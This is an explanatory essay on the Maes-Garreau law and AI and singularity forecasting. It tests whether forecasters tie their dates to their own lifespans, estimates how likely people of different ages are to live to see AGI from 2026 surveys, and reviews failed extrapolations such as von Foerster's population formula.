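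Maes didn't publish the talk or keep the data. Joel Garreau, a journalist, later noticed the same hope and thought it extended to other technologies. Kevin Kelly, a *Wired* editor, turned their observations into a law in *The Maes-Garreau Point* (2007). He defined the point as the latest date a prediction can come true while the person who made it is still alive. The law is that most favourable predictions about future technology fall by that date.

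Kelly collected all the singularity predictions he could find, and in half of them the event came before the forecaster turned 100. This is a much weaker pattern than the one Maes reported. A 45-year-old who expects to live to 100 has 55 years left, so an honest forecast of anything likely to happen in the next half-century will fall within that person's life.

Another explanation Kelly offers is that people find it hard to imagine the world after their own deaths, particularly if change is speeding up, so the futures they can picture tend to be ones they could live to see. This explanation doesn't involve a wish for immortality.

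Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested the law on a larger collection. Researchers had searched the literature for predictions about AI made since 1950 and found 257, of which 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, for example by taking the midpoint of a range. For 55 of them, it was possible to estimate when the forecaster would die. If the law held in its strong form, the predicted dates would cluster around the expected deaths. Only 12 of the 55 (22%) fell within five years of the expected death, compared with about 18% if the dates had been spread evenly over the 30 years before and after it.

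That test is slightly biased against the law because it also counts dates just after death, whereas the law is that dates fall just before it. An earlier version of the analysis, in the LessWrong post *AI timeline predictions*, lists individual results for a smaller sample of 37 predictions. Nine of them fall in the expected year of death or the ten years before it, more than in any other period of that length. This is only weak evidence for the law, because the numbers are small and some period had to contain the most predictions.

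Sotala also checked the weaker claim that people expect human-level AI within their own lifetimes. Assuming that everyone lives to 80, 31 of 65 predictions fell within the forecaster's lifetime. Some people had made several predictions. When only each person's earliest was counted, the figure was 19 of 46, so fewer than half of these forecasters expected to live to see human-level AI.

Age offers another test. If people tied their forecasts to their own deaths, a 30-year-old would tend to predict AI in about 50 years and a 60-year-old in about 20. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a correlation of −0.017, practically zero, between age and predicted time to AI in a later version of the same data.

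AI Impacts points out that human-level AI wouldn't by itself save anyone from death, whereas mind copying or a singularity might. The law could therefore hold for the predictions that Maes studied and fail for the ones that Armstrong and Sotala studied. Nobody seems to have tested it on a large collection of singularity forecasts.

Armstrong and Sotala found more support for a different suspicion, that forecasters always predict AI will arrive in 15 to 25 years. About a third of the predictions they examined fell in that range. A forecaster who chooses such a date can claim to be working on something important without much risk of being proved wrong while still employed. Such a date also falls within the lifetime of most people under 60, so a habit of choosing such dates could look like the Maes-Garreau law.

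Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found a mistake in another part of Armstrong and Sotala's paper. They had reported that experts and non-experts made indistinguishable predictions, but they had apparently misread a spreadsheet column that recorded how people reached their predictions. Some forecasters, including Kurzweil and Good, appeared in both groups. After Armstrong re-sorted the forecasters, 54% of predictions by researchers working specifically on human-level AI fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers. The error doesn't affect the test of the Maes-Garreau law, which didn't use that column.

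Individual cases provide mixed evidence. Brooks, who described Maes's talk, made a list of technology forecasts on 1 January 2018. He marked some of them "Not In My Lifetime", which he explains in *Predictions Scorecard* means after 2049. Vinge expected superhuman intelligence within 30 years, but he also expected it to end the human era, which few people would look forward to.

Recent forecast dates have also moved in ways the law can't explain. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an important milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their life expectancies can't have changed by a year and a half in three months. These dates are also far too early to be the last chance for anyone likely to live past 2050 to see the milestone.

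Even if the law were true, we would learn little from it about when a singularity will come. If a forecaster would have named the same date regardless of the evidence, the date gives us no information, so we should ignore it and look at the evidence. We shouldn't conclude that the singularity will come later than forecast, or never.

### The chance of living to see it

Whether people now living would see a singularity depends on when it comes and on how long they live. If the two are independent, the chance that a person of a given age witnesses an event is

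P = Σ p(y) × s(y),

where p(y) is the chance that the event first happens in year y, s(y) is the chance that the person is still alive then, and the sum runs over all future years.

Good forecasts of a singularity are hard to find, but there are forecasts of AI that might lead to one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey of a panel that includes AI scientists, economists and people with strong forecasting records. The institute defined artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as a person doing the same work.

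The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. That gives a 20% chance for each of the four periods in the table, and a 20% chance that AGI comes later or never. The calculation spreads each period's 20% evenly over its years. The survival figures are approximate averages for each period, based on the US life table for 2019, when life expectancy was close to today's.

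| AGI arrives | Chance | Alive, if 20 now | Alive, if 40 now | Alive, if 60 now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026–2039 | 20% | 99% | 98% | 93% |
| 2040–2050 | 20% | 98% | 92% | 70% |
| 2051–2065 | 20% | 94% | 78% | 27% |
| 2066–2099 | 20% | 63% | 20% | Under 1% |
| **Chance of witnessing AGI** | | **71%** | **58%** | **38%** |

So a 20-year-old would probably live to see AGI, and a 60-year-old probably wouldn't. If the whole forecast moved 20 years later, the three chances would fall to about 56%, 35% and 10%.

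The AI Futures Project, a small group that forecasts AI progress, expects much faster change. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In its update for the second quarter of 2026, the group says its timelines have become only slightly shorter since April. Brendan Halstead, one of the three forecasters, gives a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035.

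On Halstead's figures, the chance of living to see an Automated Coder by 2035 is about 80% for people aged 20 or 40 and 78% for people aged 60. Age hardly matters because few people in any of these groups will die before then. The chance of ever seeing one is at least this high, since these figures leave out the 20% chance that the milestone comes later.

An AI that can replace programmers may not be able to replace everyone else, so comparing the Automated Coder with AGI isn't fair. The group's closest equivalent to AGI is an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. For illustration, this paragraph assumes that such an AI always arrives ten years after the Automated Coder. The assumption is cautious, because with Halstead's own adjustments the gap is ten years or less in three-quarters of his simulations. The chances of witnessing this AI would then be at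 least 79%, 77% and 67% for the three ages. The choice between the slow and fast forecasts therefore makes little difference to a 20-year-old's chances but a large difference to a 60-year-old's.

The AI Futures Project assumes that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, without government intervention to slow it, so its figures are too high as predictions of what will happen. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel may be too cautious. Its median expert expected the best AI model to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. A model reached 3.1 hours on that measure in early May, before the survey had closed.

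AGI isn't a singularity either. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate about a 50% chance of an accelerating feedback loop in AI software. If AGI had a 50% chance of leading quickly to a singularity, the figures in the table would halve, to about 35%, 29% and 19%.

The panel also answered a question closer to Vinge's idea, using the statistician Nate Silver's scale for ranking technologies by their effect on society. Electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Experts gave an average chance of 11% that AI would reach level 10 by 2040, and 24% for level 9. Vinge compared the singularity to the rise of human life on Earth, so level 10 seems the nearest match. Most people who are 60 now will still be alive in 2040, so their chance of seeing such a change by then is only slightly below 11%.

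Survival rates could change. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, from the same institute, mentions a 10-year jump in life expectancy among the possible benefits of rapid AI progress. But such a gain would help someone witness the arrival of AGI only if it came before AGI. Even if nobody died before 2100, the panel's forecast would give everyone an 80% chance of witnessing it, a large improvement for people aged 60 and a small one for people aged 20. A war or pandemic could lower everyone's chances.

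In this calculation, lifespan matters only because a person has to be alive when the event happens. The calculation sets no limit on how much change a person can witness in a lifetime.

### Forecasts whose dates have come

Some forecasts of a singularity, or something like it, are old enough for us to check. Fisher and Severini describe one by the American historian Henry Adams in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025). In 1904 Adams proposed a "Law of Acceleration", based partly on the growth of coal output, which he thought had doubled every ten years since 1840. He later extended the law to human thought.

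In a 1909 essay, Adams divided history into phases and supposed that each phase's length in years was the square root of the previous one's. The mechanical phase lasted 300 years, from 1600 to 1900. An electric phase would therefore last about 17 years, until 1917, and an "ethereal" phase about four more, bringing thought to the limit of its possibilities in 1921. If the mechanical phase lasted until 2000 instead, the same rule gave a final date of about 2025.

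The end that Adams described came on neither date, and his rule could never have worked, because its results depend on the unit of time. Counted in years, the mechanical phase lasted 300, and the square root of 300 is about 17, so the electric phase would last about 17 years. Counted in centuries, the mechanical phase lasted 3, and the square root of 3 is 1.73, so the electric phase would last 173 years and the ethereal phase another 132, until 2205. Coal output also stopped doubling every ten years. At that rate it would have grown almost 6,000-fold from 1900 to 2025, but it grew only about elevenfold.

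In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a more careful forecast in the journal *Science*. They found that world population over the previous two thousand years roughly followed the formula

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where t is the date in years. This is hyperbolic growth, and N becomes infinite at t = 2026.87, which is 13 November 2026. The three put a margin of five and a half years on the date. The exact day was presumably something of a joke, because it is a Friday the 13th and von Foerster's birthday. He would have been 115, so he can't have chosen it in the hope of being there.

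| Date | Formula, billions | Actual population, billions |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 |
| 7 October 2026 | About 1,700 | 8.3 |

The actual population stayed slightly ahead of the formula until the mid-1990s, so comparing totals would have seemed to confirm the formula for more than 30 years. The error was visible earlier in the growth rate. The formula predicted that the rate would rise from 1.5% a year in 1960 to 2.7% in 1990, but it peaked at a little over 2% in the 1960s and is now below 1%. On 7 October 2026, the formula required the population to double in about 18 days, which is impossible because a pregnancy takes nine months.

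Von Foerster and his colleagues had a causal explanation for the forecast. They thought that people cooperate against nature, so a larger population is better at keeping its members alive and grows faster. This was partly true for most of history. But as people became richer and better educated, and fewer of their children died, they chose to have smaller families. The average number of births per woman fell from about five in the early 1960s to a little over two now, and population growth slowed long before people ran out of food or space.

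The exponential version of Modis's milestone curve, with five milestones due by 2021, failed in a similar way. I. J. Good's forecast rested instead on an argument about machines designing better machines. In a passage that Vinge quotes, Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

Vinge's forecast is still open. In 1993 he wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for 30 years, so Vinge gave dates to keep his own "thirty years" from shifting as time passed. He died in March 2024, at 79, more than six years before the end of the period he gave.

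If the Forecasting Research Institute's panel is right, the event probably won't happen within Vinge's window. Spreading the panel's first 20% of probability evenly over the years it covers gives only about a 6% chance of AGI by the end of 2030. The AI Futures Project's dates make it much more plausible that Vinge will be right. But he didn't say how to test whether a machine is more intelligent than people, so people may disagree about the result.

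Vinge said what he would expect to see if no singularity was coming. Engineers would fail to automate the design of better hardware, and its performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s. There would be very powerful computers, but nothing would "wake up". Processor clock speeds largely stopped rising around then, but computing per dollar kept improving. So the failure he described didn't happen, although other kinds of failure remain possible.

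### What a failed extrapolation shows

Armstrong and Sotala distinguish causal models, which explain why something will happen, from predictions that simply extend a trend. A broken trend shows that a close fit to the past was not enough reason to expect the trend to continue. This counts against singularity forecasts that rest mainly on extending a curve, but it doesn't refute a separate causal argument. Population failed to become infinite because people had fewer children, which has no bearing on whether AI systems can do AI research.

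The failure of Good's predicted date doesn't refute his causal argument, which nobody can test until an ultraintelligent machine exists. But his confidence about the date was misplaced, and many similar mistakes are a reason to distrust predicted dates in general. Armstrong and Sotala found 15 predictions of AI whose dates had already passed. Those forecasters had mostly thought AI was about as many years away as later forecasters did.

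The two kinds of forecast are also hard to separate, because most causal forecasts get their dates from trends. Vinge's argument was about what superhuman intelligence would do, but he based his predicted range of dates largely on the steady improvement of hardware. The AI Futures Project has a causal model of how AI speeds up AI research, and uses trends to estimate when the process will reach each stage.

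Its simplest model starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work. Kokotajlo estimates that it is now 2, that the amount above 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The amount above 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The model therefore predicts an Automated Coder in spring 2028.

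The starting point has little effect on the answer. Kokotajlo's lower bound for present uplift is 1.04, from a METR study that METR itself considers biased downwards. Starting there adds less than two years, as does doubling every ten months instead of every five. The estimates of 2 for present uplift and five months for the doubling time rely partly on surveys in which Anthropic's employees judged how much its own AI helps them. Kokotajlo thinks the employees probably overestimate this.

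The group also extrapolates from the length of coding tasks that AI can complete and from AI companies' revenue. All three methods give similar dates, which is mildly reassuring, but the forecasters admit they may have unconsciously chosen assumptions that fit their existing views. The three trends also aren't independent, since they all reflect the same recent progress and could all slow for the same reason.

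A better test of a trend is to ask what keeps it going. Armstrong and Sotala suggest imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the trend would have survived. They think Moore's law would have survived most changes short of a major catastrophe or the end of the market economy. Von Foerster's curve does badly on this test because it would have broken sooner if cheap contraception and schooling for girls had spread earlier.

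They also separate progress that needs only more work from progress that needs a new insight. Forecasters can often estimate how long a known kind of work will take, but mathematicians rarely try to predict when someone will solve a famous problem. Current trends are a reasonable guide to when AI will match human experts if that needs only more computing power and engineering. If it needs a new insight, the trends are not a reasonable guide, and AI could reach that level well after the dates they imply.

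Von Foerster's forecast failed because people who could have had larger families didn't want them. Feedback in AI research also depends partly on choice, since companies have to keep funding the research and governments have to allow it. The AI Futures Project's forecasts leave out the possibility that companies or governments will decide to stop or slow the research.
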